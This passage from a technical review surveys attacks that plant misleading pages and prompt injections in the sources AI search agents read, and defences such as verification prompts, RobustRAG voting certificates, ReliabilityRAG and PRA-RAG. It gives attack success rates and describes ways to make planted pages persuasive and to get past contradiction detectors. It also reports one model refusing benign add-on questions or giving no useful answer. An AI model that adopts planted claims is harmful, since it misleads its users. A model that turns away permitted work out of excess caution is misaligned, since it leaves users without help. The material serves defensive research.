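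The teams also treated exposure differently. In SearchGEO, the first search always returned the planted page, while Zhu and colleagues included runs in which the agent never found it. For a version with up to three documents, they reported exposure and adoption separately. With the model Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker was exposed in 72.0% of runs and adopted the conclusion in 76.4% of those, or 55.0% of all runs. With the same model, DeerFlow was exposed in 94.0% of runs and adopted the conclusion in 76.0% of all runs, so most of the gap came from exposure.

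Rank probably matters less than the *Synthetic Web* result might suggest. Shah and Ozgur tested only first place, but three other teams compared positions and found small differences. In the MisKnow-Agent experiments with up to three documents, adoption averaged 66.2% at the top of the search results and 64.5% at the bottom. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect with three pages, and Dong and colleagues found only a somewhat higher rate in first place. In the last two experiments, the agents usually received the text of the results along with the list. First place may matter more when an agent sees only titles and excerpts and has to choose what to open.

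How the planted page was presented mattered more. With up to three documents, Zhu and colleagues found average adoption of 61.0% when the false conclusion appeared in research papers, 53.0% in blogs, 44.0% in news articles and 37.5% in social-media posts. Gemini Deep Research was especially sensitive to the institution behind a document, with adoption of 54% for prestigious institutions and 8% for obscure ones. In *DRNoise*, replacing the trade review with a hedged forum post from an anonymous author lowered adoption from 84.0% to 54.3%, but replacing it with an official audit report did not raise adoption. An attacker may therefore need only a page that looks ordinary and professional.

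Agents also adopt a false claim less often when it is implausible. Yang and colleagues found that adoption dropped from 68.0% to 12.6% when the altered results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor.

A model's existing knowledge gives it some protection against a false page. *Synthetic Web* and *DRNoise* remove this protection by using invented facts, which helps explain their large effects. In SearchGEO, the forged-credentials page succeeded in 2.1% of trials on finance and 7.0% on health, compared with 23.8% on both law and consumer software. Models may have firmer standard advice on finance and health, but SearchGEO didn't test this explanation.

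Knowing the correct answer does not reliably protect a model. All 14 models in the study by Yang and colleagues knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading altered results.

A model that resists planted pages on familiar subjects may still accept them on new ones. In the main SearchGEO test, GPT-5.4-mini never recommended the invented brand after a one-page attack. Chen and colleagues then asked it to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a recent open-source AI assistant. The model accepted a nonexistent add-on in all 12 trials that used a single planted source. Installing an add-on gives its author a way into the user's system, so a bad add-on recommendation could do more harm than a bad product recommendation.

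A planted page also tends to have less effect when the agent does more research after finding it. When Zhu and colleagues introduced up to three documents in the first search, agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports. When they introduced them just before the agent wrote its report, the figure was 85.5%. Later searches apparently gave the agents a chance to find better evidence or drop the false claim. But an agent that searches more is not necessarily harder to mislead. In SearchGEO, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.9 searches per case and GPT-5.4-mini only 1.4, yet 9.1% of attacks succeeded against DeepSeek and 0.8% against GPT-5.4-mini.

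The software an agent runs in can make one model easier to mislead and another harder. Chen and colleagues repeated their test with three models running inside OpenClaw instead of a basic search program. The success rate of the forged-credentials page rose from 27.3% to 59.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 22.7% to 11.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 25.0% to 15.9% for MiniMax M2.7. The researchers didn't identify which part of OpenClaw caused the changes. A developer who picks a model for its low rate in a published test should therefore retest it in the finished product.

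### Verification prompts and other mitigations

The easiest defence is to tell the agent to verify what it reads. Shah and Ozgur tested no mitigations, but their standard prompt already told agents to be skeptical and to compare several sources, and GPT-5's accuracy still fell to 18.2%. The other four teams, as well as Yang and colleagues, compared agents with and without an added instruction. Dong and colleagues found that a reminder about unreliable websites was largely ineffective. The table gives the results of the remaining four studies.

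| Test | Adoption without the instruction | Adoption with it |
|---|---|---|
| *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4 | 84.0% | 69.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues, DeerFlow with three models, up to three documents | 60–76% | 37–57% |
| Chen and colleagues, forged credentials, Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 25.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, forged credentials, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.7% | 18.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, forged credentials, MiniMax M2.7 | 25.0% | 4.5% |
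| Yang and colleagues, altered search results, average of six models | 75.4% | 70.0% |

Every figure improved, but most of the gains were modest. Each SearchGEO rate comes from 44 trials, so Gemini's improvement amounts to one trial and DeepSeek's to two. MiniMax improved much more, from 11 successful attacks to 2.

More specific instructions worked better in *DRNoise*. One version warned GPT-5.4 that some documents might be summaries that state an answer directly, and told it to check such answers against the underlying records. Adoption fell from 84.0% to 19.8%. This shows that GPT-5.4 can do the necessary checking when told what to look for. But the warning describes the planted document almost exactly, so a designer can't count on the same gain against an unforeseen attack.

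An instruction can also make an agent distrust good sources. Yang and colleagues told models to compare search results with what they already knew. This lowered adoption to 67.6%, further than the verification prompt did, but accuracy with unaltered results dropped from 94.2% to 90.9%. With the verification prompt, that accuracy stayed at 94.2%.

Forcing an agent to keep searching seems more promising than advising it to. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a budget of nine searches. Attacks succeeded 74.3% of the time when the model decided when to stop, but 36.7% of the time when it had to use all nine searches. However, the planted page appeared only in the first search, so every later search returned only real results. On the live web, later searches might return the planted page again.

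A model often recognizes a false document when checking it is the only task. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web access had all judged it false, and three of those models also ran the agents that adopted the documents' conclusions. The researchers therefore added a second agent to check each important claim in the finished report. This lowered adoption from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. Combining the check with the verification prompt cut the lowest adoption rate to 15%, but with Intern-S1-Pro the combination did slightly worse than either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same material as the first agent, so it could find the planted documents again and take them as confirmation.

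Filtering pages before the agent reads them has similar limits. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as a filter. It caught 44.2% of the unreliable websites and cut the attacks' success rate roughly in half. Many of the websites it caught were easy to spot, because the researchers hadn't tried to make them inconspicuous.

In tests by Yang and colleagues, labels and further training did little to stop models from adopting false results. Labeling the altered results as low in reliability reduced average adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%. Training three models to prefer answers that resisted false results lowered adoption by at most 4.7 percentage points, and the model that improved most became slightly less accurate when given correct results. Across the web-search tests and similar tests with a tool that runs code, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false result mentioned a problem.

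Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best record in SearchGEO, but it was sometimes too suspicious. Chen and colleagues asked it about OpenClaw add-ons for high-stakes tasks such as payroll and trading, without planting anything. It rejected OpenClaw itself, or the idea of using its add-ons, in 8 of 10 cases. It gave no useful answer in any of the 10, whereas GPT-5.4-mini answered all of them sensibly. In four milder versions, where the add-on only had to read information, Claude no longer rejected OpenClaw but still gave no useful answer in three.

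## Answering from each source separately, then voting

In most of those experiments, the model read the planted page together with the true ones, so nothing limited how far one page could change the answer. A designer can set a limit by having the model answer from each source separately and having a program combine the answers. With ten sources, a planted page then controls only one answer in ten, and a program can calculate how much one answer could change the result. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach for models that write free text, in a system called RobustRAG.

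### Separate answers and two ways to combine them

RobustRAG splits the k passages that a search returns into non-overlapping groups, by default one passage per group. The model answers the question separately for each group, seeing only that group's passages, and writes "I don't know" if they contain nothing relevant. A planted passage therefore can't affect the answers from other groups. This also limits prompt injection, since an instruction hidden in one passage can control only that group's answer.

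For a multiple-choice question, a program can count the votes. Free text is harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. If the program counts only identical answers together, honest answers split their votes because their wording varies, and a few identical planted answers can win. *SMSR* (2026) explains this problem for poisoned agent memory. RobustRAG has two methods that avoid it.

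One method counts keywords. A program picks out the informative words and phrases in each answer and counts how many answers contain each of them. Repeating a word within an answer makes no difference, so one planted passage can add at most 1 to any count. The program then drops every keyword with a count below the threshold μ:

μ = min(α × n, β)

Here n is the number of groups that gave an answer, and α and β are settings. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3, so a keyword needs a count of 2 when all ten groups answer. The model then answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without the passages. If nine passages name Everest and a planted one names Mount Fuji, "Fuji" has a count of only 1 and is left out of the final prompt.

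The other method combines probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. RobustRAG gets these probabilities from each group separately and adds them up. If the top token leads the runner-up by more than a margin η, that token comes next in the answer. Otherwise, RobustRAG uses the token the model would choose without any passages. A probability can't exceed 1, so one planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

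### How to compute a certificate

These limits make it possible to issue a certificate, which is a proof that no planted text can push the result below a stated level. Suppose an attacker can insert k′ passages with any content at any rank, and knows the question, the model and the defence. Let M(r, a) be a score for response r when the reference answer is a. The defence has τ-robustness on that question if

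M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every response r′ that k′ planted passages could produce

If the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a question with τ = 1 gets a correct answer whatever the attacker writes. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which a program can prove this. The attacker could write infinitely many texts, but RobustRAG reduces them to a limited number of outcomes, so the program can check each one.

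Suppose a search returns ten passages, of which six favour purifier A, two favour B and two don't answer. A planted passage that favours B takes one of the ten places, so it also displaces a genuine one. If the displaced passage favoured A, the vote changes from 6–2 to 5–3, and A still wins. The same swap would turn a 5–4 vote for A into a 5–4 vote for B.

An inserted passage always pushes out the lowest-ranked one, so the program can be more precise by counting only the votes of the top nine passages and certifying the winner if its lead is greater than 1. If the tenth passage had favoured B, the 5–4 vote would be 5–3 among the top nine, and one planted vote could only bring it back to 5–4. A 5–4 vote can therefore be safe or unsafe, depending on which answer the lowest-ranked passage favours. An attacker who edits existing pages can choose which one to change, so a certificate against editing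 is harder to get.

For the keyword method, suppose the question is what kind of filter purifier A uses, and the nine remaining true passages all give an answer. "HEPA" appears in seven answers, and "carbon" and "washable" appear in one each. The planted answer brings the total to ten, so the threshold is 2. "HEPA" passes whatever the attacker does, while "carbon" and "washable" pass only if the planted answer repeats them. Any other word appears in at most one answer, so it fails. The model can therefore receive only four sets of keywords: "HEPA" alone, "HEPA" with either of the other words, or all three. The program has the model answer from each set and certifies the question if all four answers are correct.

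Each additional word just below the threshold doubles the number of sets. Xiang and colleagues count a question as uncertified if there are more than 15 such words, because checking more than 32,768 sets would take too long.

The check also works only if the threshold is higher than k′. With the settings above, if only four true passages give an answer, the planted answer is the fifth and the threshold falls to 1. Any word in the planted answer then passes, and no program can list every word an attacker might choose. The published pseudocode doesn't test for this case, so an implementation should include a rule that leaves such questions uncertified.

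For the probability method, let d be the top token's lead when only the remaining true passages count. The next token then depends on d as follows:

- If d > η + k′, it is always the top token.
- If |η − k′| < d ≤ η + k′, it is either the top token or the one the model would choose without passages.
- If 0 < d ≤ η − k′, it is always the one the model would choose without passages.
- In all other cases, the attacker may be able to choose the token, and certification fails.

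Each step with two possible tokens can double the number of possible answers, so ten such steps can produce 1,024. The program scores all of them, and the lowest score is τ. For some of the longer answers, Xiang and colleagues scored only a random sample of 100. A sample can miss the worst answer, so in those cases τ is an estimate rather than a proven minimum.

The program needs the unattacked passages and the correct answer to compute any of these certificates. The certificates measure how well a defence performs on test questions, but a running agent can't compute one for a new question.

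### Results, and the gap between 71% and 38%

Xiang and colleagues asked the models 100 questions from each of two sets, including RealtimeQA, which covers current events, and had them write 50 biographies. The models got ten passages from Google Search for each question and biography, and the certificates cover one planted passage. The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers, except for the biographies, which another language model scored out of 100.

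| Task | Model and method | No search | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Llama-2, vote | 21 | 79 | 78 | 69 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Mistral-7B, keywords | 8 | 69 | 71 | 38 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | GPT-3.5, keywords | 2 | 65 | 56 | 38 |
| Natural Questions, short answers | Llama-2, probabilities | 10 | 57 | 53 | 36 |
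| Biographies | Mistral-7B, probabilities | 59 | 78 | 63 | 51 |

With Mistral-7B and keyword aggregation, RobustRAG answered 71% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. Its certified accuracy was 38%. Ordinary RAG had no certified accuracy because it puts all the passages in one prompt, where any of them might determine the answer.

The certificate means that 38 of the 100 questions get a correct answer whatever the planted passage contains. RobustRAG answered another 33 correctly without an attack, but there is no proof that those answers would stay correct under one. Some of these questions may have had too many keywords near the threshold to check. For others, at least one possible set of keywords led to a wrong answer. To exploit that, an attacker would have to identify that set and get the model to write exactly those words.

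Real attacks did much less damage than the gap might suggest. RobustRAG still answered 72% of the questions correctly both under a prompt injection and under a passage that repeated a false claim ten times, while ordinary RAG fell to 5% and 16%. RobustRAG's accuracy against the worst possible attack on these questions must therefore lie between 38% and 72%.

The attacker's chosen answer appeared in 66% and 80% of ordinary RAG's responses, but in 15% of RobustRAG's. Xiang and colleagues summarize their results as a fall in attack success from over 90% to about 10%, which fits the Llama-2 results better than these. With Llama-2 and keywords, the injection's success rate on RealtimeQA dropped from 97% to 12%.

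Certified accuracy is much higher for multiple-choice questions because a program can compare the answers directly. Mistral-7B reached 71% on the multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA. Certified accuracy there stayed above 50% when three of the ten passages were planted. It falls to zero when five are planted, because the true passages can no longer outnumber the planted ones.

Planted pages can't affect a model that never searches, so its accuracy is a useful comparison. Mistral-7B answered only 8% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly from memory, so a guaranteed accuracy of 38% with search is a large improvement. On Natural Questions, it answered 30% correctly from memory, but its guaranteed accuracy with search was 26% or 29%, depending on the method. Its guaranteed score for biographies was also lower than its score without search. When a model already knows a subject fairly well, its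 guaranteed accuracy with search may be no better than its accuracy without it. When nobody attacked, though, searching doubled Mistral-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions.

Editing an existing passage is a stronger attack than inserting one. When the attacker could edit any one of the ten passages, certified accuracy on RealtimeQA fell from 38% to 28% with keywords and from 37% to 23% with probabilities.

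The three models were already old by 2026. A newer model might get the right answer from more of the passages, which would raise certified accuracy, but confirming this would require rerunning the calculation.

### An earlier use against poisoned training data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses the same idea to protect image classifiers from poisoned training data. It divides the training images into partitions, trains a separate classifier on each, and has the classifiers vote on every new image. Adding or removing one training image changes only one partition, and therefore at most one vote. As with a replaced source, the result is safe as long as the number of changes is less than about half the lead. For handwritten digits, the method guaranteed that inserting more than 500 training images would not change the classification of at least half of the test images.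 For CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, the number was nine.

Levine and Feizi assign each image to a partition by a calculation on the image itself, so adding one image never moves another. RobustRAG groups passages by search rank, so when groups contain more than one passage, a planted passage can push others into different groups. Suppose the groups are passages 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. If a planted passage ranks first, it is grouped with passage 1, and the other groups become passages 2 and 3, and 4 and 5. Only one group contains the planted passage, but every group has changed and might give a different answer. The certificate therefore has to cover every position in which the planted passage could appear.

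Partitioning also works for models that generate text, and the protection is again stronger than the certificates guarantee. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports that, for one target subject, an attack that altered 10% of the training data succeeded in 35.7% of cases against a single model and 1.5% against 20 models that voted on each token.

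### What isolation costs

With ten passages, the keyword method needs up to eleven model calls per question. Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. Time rose less than the number of calls because each prompt contains only one passage. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found longer delays, with RobustRAG's keyword method taking 26–27 seconds per question and their own defence about 6 seconds. The probability method is also impractical with some commercial models. Xiang and colleagues left it out for GPT-3.5 because it would have needed a separate request for every token from every passage.

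Isolation also depends on having enough passages that each answer the question on their own. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) argue in *RAGPart & RAGMask* that real searches rarely return enough of them. There were no such passages in the hot-dog test.

Some questions need facts from several sources. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) gives the example of asking where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of *Darlings* formed his band. One passage says that *Darlings* is an album by Kevin Drew, another that his band formed in Toronto, and a third that the buses leave from the Toronto Coach Terminal. A model that reads each passage separately will probably answer "I don't know" each time.

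Larger groups can help if the right passages end up together, but they leave fewer groups to outvote a planted passage. With groups of three, the probability method no longer lost accuracy on RealtimeQA compared with ordinary RAG, but its certified accuracy dropped.

Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into parts and applying RobustRAG to each. *DeFT-RAG* splits questions, though not to defend against planted text. The whole answer would be harder to certify than any single part, because every part has to be correct. If an agent could certify each of three parts 38% of the time, and independently, it could certify all three only about 5% of the time.

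The measured effect on such questions is less clear. Tan and colleagues tested RobustRAG on HotpotQA, whose questions are designed to need more than one passage. Without an attack, Mistral-7B scored 57% with RobustRAG and 55% with ordinary RAG. Vicuna-7B's score fell from 55% with ordinary RAG to 44% with RobustRAG, but its score fell even more on two ordinary question sets. When 20% of the passages were planted, attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded 24% of the time on HotpotQA, compared with 9% on Natural Questions.

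Isolation might make things worse when only the planted page states an answer directly. If a model read the documents in the *DRNoise* supplier task separately, it would mostly answer "I don't know" from the true records, and the planted review that names the wrong supplier could win with a single vote. Those "I don't know" answers would also lower RobustRAG's keyword threshold, so the wrong name would pass.

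Long answers lose more quality than short ones. Mistral-7B's biographies scored 78.4 with ordinary RAG and 64.8 with the keyword method, which can't preserve all the detail in several paragraphs. The probability method scored 71.2 with a low margin η and 63.4 with a high one. A high margin makes certification easier because more tokens come from the model's memory, but the biography uses less of what the search found.

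The guarantee is also stated in terms of passages, not pages. An attacker who plants one page could therefore get several votes, one for each chunk, unless the designer puts all chunks from the same page into one group.

The guarantee also doesn't cover an agent's later searches. It depends on the true passages staying the same, apart from those the planted ones push out, but a planted page can change them by altering the agent's next query. The agent could avoid this by basing new queries only on the combined answer.

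### Successors

Voting doesn't always reduce attack success as much as it did for Xiang and colleagues. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) had a model answer from each passage separately and grouped answers with similar meanings before counting them. The attack success rate fell from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and to 31.4% with ten. Adding defences at the retrieval stage lowered it to 21.3%, but the system then took 11 times as long.

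Tan and colleagues avoid the repeated model calls by comparing passages before the model reads them. Their program forms every set of three from eight passages and represents each set as a point, with similar texts close together. It finds the smallest region containing more than half of the points, takes the set at its centre, and gives the model a weighted average of the three passages' representations. With 20% of the passages planted, attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded in 1–3% of cases.

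These sets overlap, so one planted passage affects many of them. With one planted passage, 35 of the 56 sets are clean, but with two, only 20 are, fewer than the majority the proof requires. Eight separate votes could still withstand two planted passages if the true ones agreed. The certificate also limits only how far the representation can move, and a small movement might still change the model's answer.

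*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) isolates documents within a single model call. It changes the model's attention, the mechanism that lets one part of a text affect how the model processes another, so that documents can't influence each other. The model still draws on all of them when it writes the answer, so nothing limits how much any one document can affect that answer.

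*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) adds information about reliability, such as search rank, and samples the more reliable documents more often. RobustRAG ignores rank because attackers can manipulate it. The better choice depends on how hard it is for a planted page to reach the top of the results.

### Private voting over retrieved documents

Privacy researchers have built very similar systems. In *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024) wanted to stop a system's answers from revealing the contents of a confidential document, such as a medical record. Their program divides the retrieved documents into random groups, has the model propose the next token from each group, and adds randomness to the vote. Zhang (2026) points out in *From One Query to Many* that with random grouping, changing one document changes at most one vote, whereas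 with grouping by rank it could change several.

Every private vote uses part of a fixed privacy budget, so long answers can stop early. When asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, one version wrote "The Great Gatsby is a" and stopped. A second version saves budget by holding a private vote only when the groups' output differs from what the model would write without documents.

The second version did better than a model without documents once ε, the limit from differential privacy, reached about 10. An ε of 10 is far too loose to protect against a planted document, because changing one document can multiply an answer's probability by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is enough to raise it from 0.003% to 66%. The guarantee also weakens when an agent builds one conclusion from many private answers, because their values of ε add up.

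Tang, Flemings and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use keywords. The model writes one answer from each of 80 documents, and a program counts the words in those answers. It releases a list of the most frequent words only if the count for the last word on the list exceeds the count for the next most frequent word by more than 2, with noise added to the test. With the privacy parameter ε set to 2, a small Llama model scored 22.55 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, barely above its score of 21.67 without documents.

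An agent that needs protection only from planted pages could use the same test without the noise. Replacing one document can lower one word's count by 1 and raise another's by 1, so if the number of keywords is fixed in advance and the observed lead is greater than 2, no single replaced document can have changed which words are on the list. Unlike RobustRAG's certificates, this check works on the documents the agent received, even if one of them is planted. But it guarantees only the list of keywords, and the honest documents may be wrong. An attacker could also narrow the lead so that the test fails and the agent has to answer without the documents.

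## Dropping sources that disagree with the majority

Voting protects an answer by reducing each source to a single vote or a few keywords, which is why RobustRAG's biographies lost so much detail. A designer can instead remove suspicious sources first and let the model read the rest in full. Two recent defences treat a source as suspicious if it disagrees with the majority. *ReliabilityRAG* looks for sources whose answers contradict each other. PRA-RAG, by Tan and colleagues, represents texts as points and looks for those far from the rest.

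### A graph of contradictions

Like RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG first has the model answer the question from each document alone. A program discards any document for which the model answers "I don't know". A second, much smaller model then compares every pair of answers. This natural language inference model judges whether one answer follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. If it gives contradiction a probability of at least 0.5, the program marks the two documents as contradictory.

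These marks form a graph, with a dot for each document and a line between each contradictory pair. The program finds the largest set of documents with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. The model then reads these documents together and writes the final answer.

Suppose a user asks how often purifier A needs a new filter, and a search returns five documents:

| Rank | Source | Answer from this source alone | Contradicts |
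|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Magazine test | Every 12 months | 3, 5 |
| 2 | Manual | Once a year | 3, 5 |
| 3 | Planted page | Every 3 months | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| 4 | Customer review | After about a year | 3, 5 |
| 5 | Forum post | Every 6 months | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The largest set of sources without a contradiction is 1, 2 and 4, so the model writes the answer without reading the planted page or the forum post. But the owner who wrote the forum post may live in a dusty house and really need a new filter twice a year.

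Search rank breaks ties. If the customer review had also said six months, documents 1 and 2 would form one set of two, and documents 4 and 5 another. The program orders sets by rank the way a dictionary orders words by letter, so it would keep 1 and 2. This rule can also help an attacker, because if only two documents answer the question and the planted one ranks first, the program keeps it and drops the honest one.

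The program finds the largest set by checking every possible set. Ten documents can form 1,024 sets and twenty can form about a million, which a computer can check in milliseconds. Generating the separate answers takes most of the extra time. With ten documents and Mistral-7B, the median time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

### What the guarantee requires

Suppose that the contradiction detector makes no mistakes, fewer than half of the k documents are planted, no two honest documents contradict each other, and every planted document contradicts every honest one. The honest documents then form a set without contradictions that contains more than half of the total. Any other set without contradictions that includes a planted document can't include an honest one, so it is smaller. The program therefore keeps exactly the honest documents, even if four out of ten are planted.

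Theorem 1 in *ReliabilityRAG* allows for mistakes. Let m be the number of honest documents, ε₁ the probability that the detector wrongly finds a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the probability that it misses one between an honest answer and a planted one. The theorem requires that at most one fifth of the documents are planted and that, for some μ between 0 and 1/2 and some δ between 0 and 1,

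ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

where e is about 2.718. Under these conditions, the probability that the largest set contains a planted document shrinks exponentially as k grows, once k is large enough.

With ten documents, one of them planted, m is 9. A larger μ allows more false contradictions but fewer missed ones. With δ close to zero, the most lenient choice, the limits are:

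| μ | False contradictions between honest answers (ε₁) | Missed contradictions with the planted answer (ε₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | below 0.9% | below 29.8% |
| 0.25 | below 2.8% | below 23.5% |
| just under 0.5 | below 5.6% | below 14.3% |

The detector's published accuracy is 91.2% on a standard test and 70.2% on a test of deliberately difficult pairs, so its error rates are 8.8% and 29.8%. A detector with these values of ε₁ and ε₂ would not meet the conditions, because even 8.8% is above every limit in the middle column. The actual values may be lower for two reasons. The tests use three labels, and confusing the two other than "contradiction" counts as an error but would do no harm here. Short answers to the same question may also be easier to compare than the test sentences. Checking whether the detector meets the conditions would require measuring ε₁ and ε₂ on pairs of answers from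 real searches.

At k = 10, the theorem guarantees little even if the detector is accurate enough. One step of the proof needs at least 15 documents when μ is 0.25. Another step gives exp(−μ(m − 1)/6) as an upper bound on the probability that the honest documents fail to form a large enough set, and this bound is 72% for nine honest documents. Lowering it to 5% takes 73 honest documents. But the detector has to be more accurate when there are more documents, and with 73 it could wrongly flag only 0.34% of honest pairs.

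The researchers also simulated small searches, with ε₁ at 5% and ε₂ at 20% or 40%. With ten documents, a planted document almost never entered a largest set until about three were planted. With twenty documents, about seven had to be planted. For small searches, these simulations are better evidence than the theorem.

Both the proof and the simulation assume that the detector's mistakes are independent, which is doubtful. If nine honest sources all answer "12 months", the detector compares the planted answer with nearly the same sentence nine times, and will probably be right every time or wrong every time. If it misses a contradiction 30% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it would miss all nine contradictions about once in 50,000 attempts. If the nine results always matched, it would miss all nine 30% of the time.

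### Results with one planted document

The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one of which the researchers replaced with a prompt injection. The figures are percentages of correct answers for RealtimeQA and scores out of 100 for the biographies.

| Defence | RealtimeQA, no attack | Planted first | Planted tenth | Biographies, no attack | Planted first | Planted tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
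| Ordinary RAG | 77 | 49 | 64 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71 | 68 | 70 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG's main advantage is in long answers, because the model still reads whole documents. The drop from 76% to 70% may come partly from the planted document replacing the best honest one.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, repeated the RealtimeQA test with a DeepSeek model and counted how often the attacker's answer appeared. When a false document ranked first, the attacker's answer appeared in 57% of ordinary RAG's answers, 14% of ReliabilityRAG's and 13% of RobustRAG's. When a prompt injection ranked first, the rates were 74%, 15% and 7%. ReliabilityRAG was correct more often than RobustRAG in both cases (69–70% against 62–64%), but it was no better at blocking the attacker's answer.

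Some attacks probably still succeed because too few of the retrieved documents are useful. On average, only 26% of the documents retrieved for a RealtimeQA question contained the correct answer word for word, and only 19% for TriviaQA, another question set. If those shares hold for the top ten, about two or three documents support the true answer, so a planted document ranked first may succeed with only a tie.

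The detector's accuracy also accounts for only part of ReliabilityRAG's improvement over ordinary RAG. In one test with Mistral-7B, the researchers reversed each of the detector's verdicts with a probability of 50%, so the verdicts carried no information. ReliabilityRAG still answered 51–55% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly under attack. With the normal detector, it answered 68% correctly when the planted document ranked first and 60% when it ranked tenth, while ordinary RAG answered 49% and 12%. Dropping documents almost at random sometimes removes the planted one, so part of the improvement would occur even if the detector couldn't recognize contradictions.

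An attacker who knows about the detector can aim for an answer that names both the true option and the false one. The detector rarely treats such an answer as contradicting the true one. In a test with the sampling version described below, this tactic let a top-ranked planted document survive the filter on 72.4% of questions, up from 61.4%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose the option that the honest documents supported. The researchers tried only this attack on the detector, so a more damaging one may exist.

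Testing documents one at a time could also miss a text that is harmless alone but misleading next to a true one. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tried to build such texts for 311 questions. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the false answer appeared for 27 questions, but it depended on the planted and true texts being together for only 7 of them. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it never depended on the two being together. This weakness seems hard to exploit for now, although the experiment covered only one way of writing such texts.

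ReliabilityRAG does much worse when true answers change over time. Chen, Lyu and colleagues built a set of 500 such questions and gave the defences new search results along with all the earlier ones. With an injection in first place, ReliabilityRAG gave the attacker's answer 42.7% of the time, compared with 87.0% for ordinary RAG and 18.6% for RobustRAG. Genuine pages from different dates contradict each other, so they may split into smaller sets instead of forming one majority. The number of planted documents also varied over time, so these rates don't measure the effect of a single one.

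### Search rank as a sign of reliability

ReliabilityRAG relies on it being harder for an attacker to reach the top of the search results than the bottom. Search companies have spent more than two decades fighting attempts to manipulate their rankings, so a high rank on Google is some evidence that a page is trustworthy.

However, the experiments replaced Google's ranking with a reranker's, because search results show only short extracts. A reranker measures relevance, and an attacker can write a highly relevant text. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) tested how far documents with planted instructions can climb in this kind of ranking. The strongest attack moved a document from tenth place to about fourth on average, assuming the search would still retrieve the altered document. When the researchers repeated the search after altering the documents, about one in five never reached the reranker,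 and the rest ended up about two places lower on average.

An attacker may not need to raise a page's rank. In the Cornell Tech study, Zhang and colleagues added text to pages that the agents already retrieved. A comment on a popular Reddit thread benefits from the thread's rank, even though the search engine has never evaluated the commenter.

Rank matters more in the version of ReliabilityRAG for long lists of results. Checking every combination of 50 documents would take far too long, so the program draws 20 samples of two documents each. The chance of drawing a document falls by 10% with each step down the list, so the first document has about a 10% chance in each draw and the fiftieth about 0.06%. The model answers from each sample, and the program builds the contradiction graph from those 20 answers.

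If planted documents have a combined weight of 10%, a sample of two documents has an 81% chance (0.9²) of containing none of them. The chance that fewer than half of the 20 samples are clean is then at most 2.1%. *ReliabilityRAG* presents this as a 97.9% chance of a robust answer. That figure also assumes that the selection step never fails when most samples are clean.

Planted documents survived the filter much more often when they ranked first. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, a planted injection survived for 61.4% of questions when it ranked first, 12.3% when it ranked twenty-fifth and 0.8% when it ranked fiftieth. One likely reason is that discarding irrelevant documents gives the remaining ones more weight. Another may be that the model sometimes gives the honest answer when a sample contains one honest and one planted document, so the program keeps both. The model did not always adopt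 an injection that survived. The attacker's answer appeared in about 22% of responses when the planted document ranked first and in about 1% when it ranked last.

Sampling by rank therefore protects well against planted pages near the bottom of the results but poorly against those at the top. It works well with a search engine that is hard to manipulate, but would be a poor choice for an agent that reads open discussion threads.

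### Choosing the most central set of texts

PRA-RAG compares sets of texts instead of separate answers. It converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text's content, and joins the embeddings in a set end to end to form a single point. The distance between two points is the angle between them, from 0 to π radians (180°).

The program selects the set at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the points. The standard setup groups eight texts into sets of three, which gives 56 points, so the ball must contain at least 29. The model receives a weighted average in which texts closer to the question count for more. Commercial models can't take embeddings as input, so for those models Tan and colleagues had a Llama model turn the average back into text.

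The guarantee needs more than half of the sets to be free of planted texts, so with sets of three it covers exactly one planted text. Smaller sets would tolerate more:

| Texts per set | Sets from eight texts | Clean sets with one planted | With two | With three | Planted texts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
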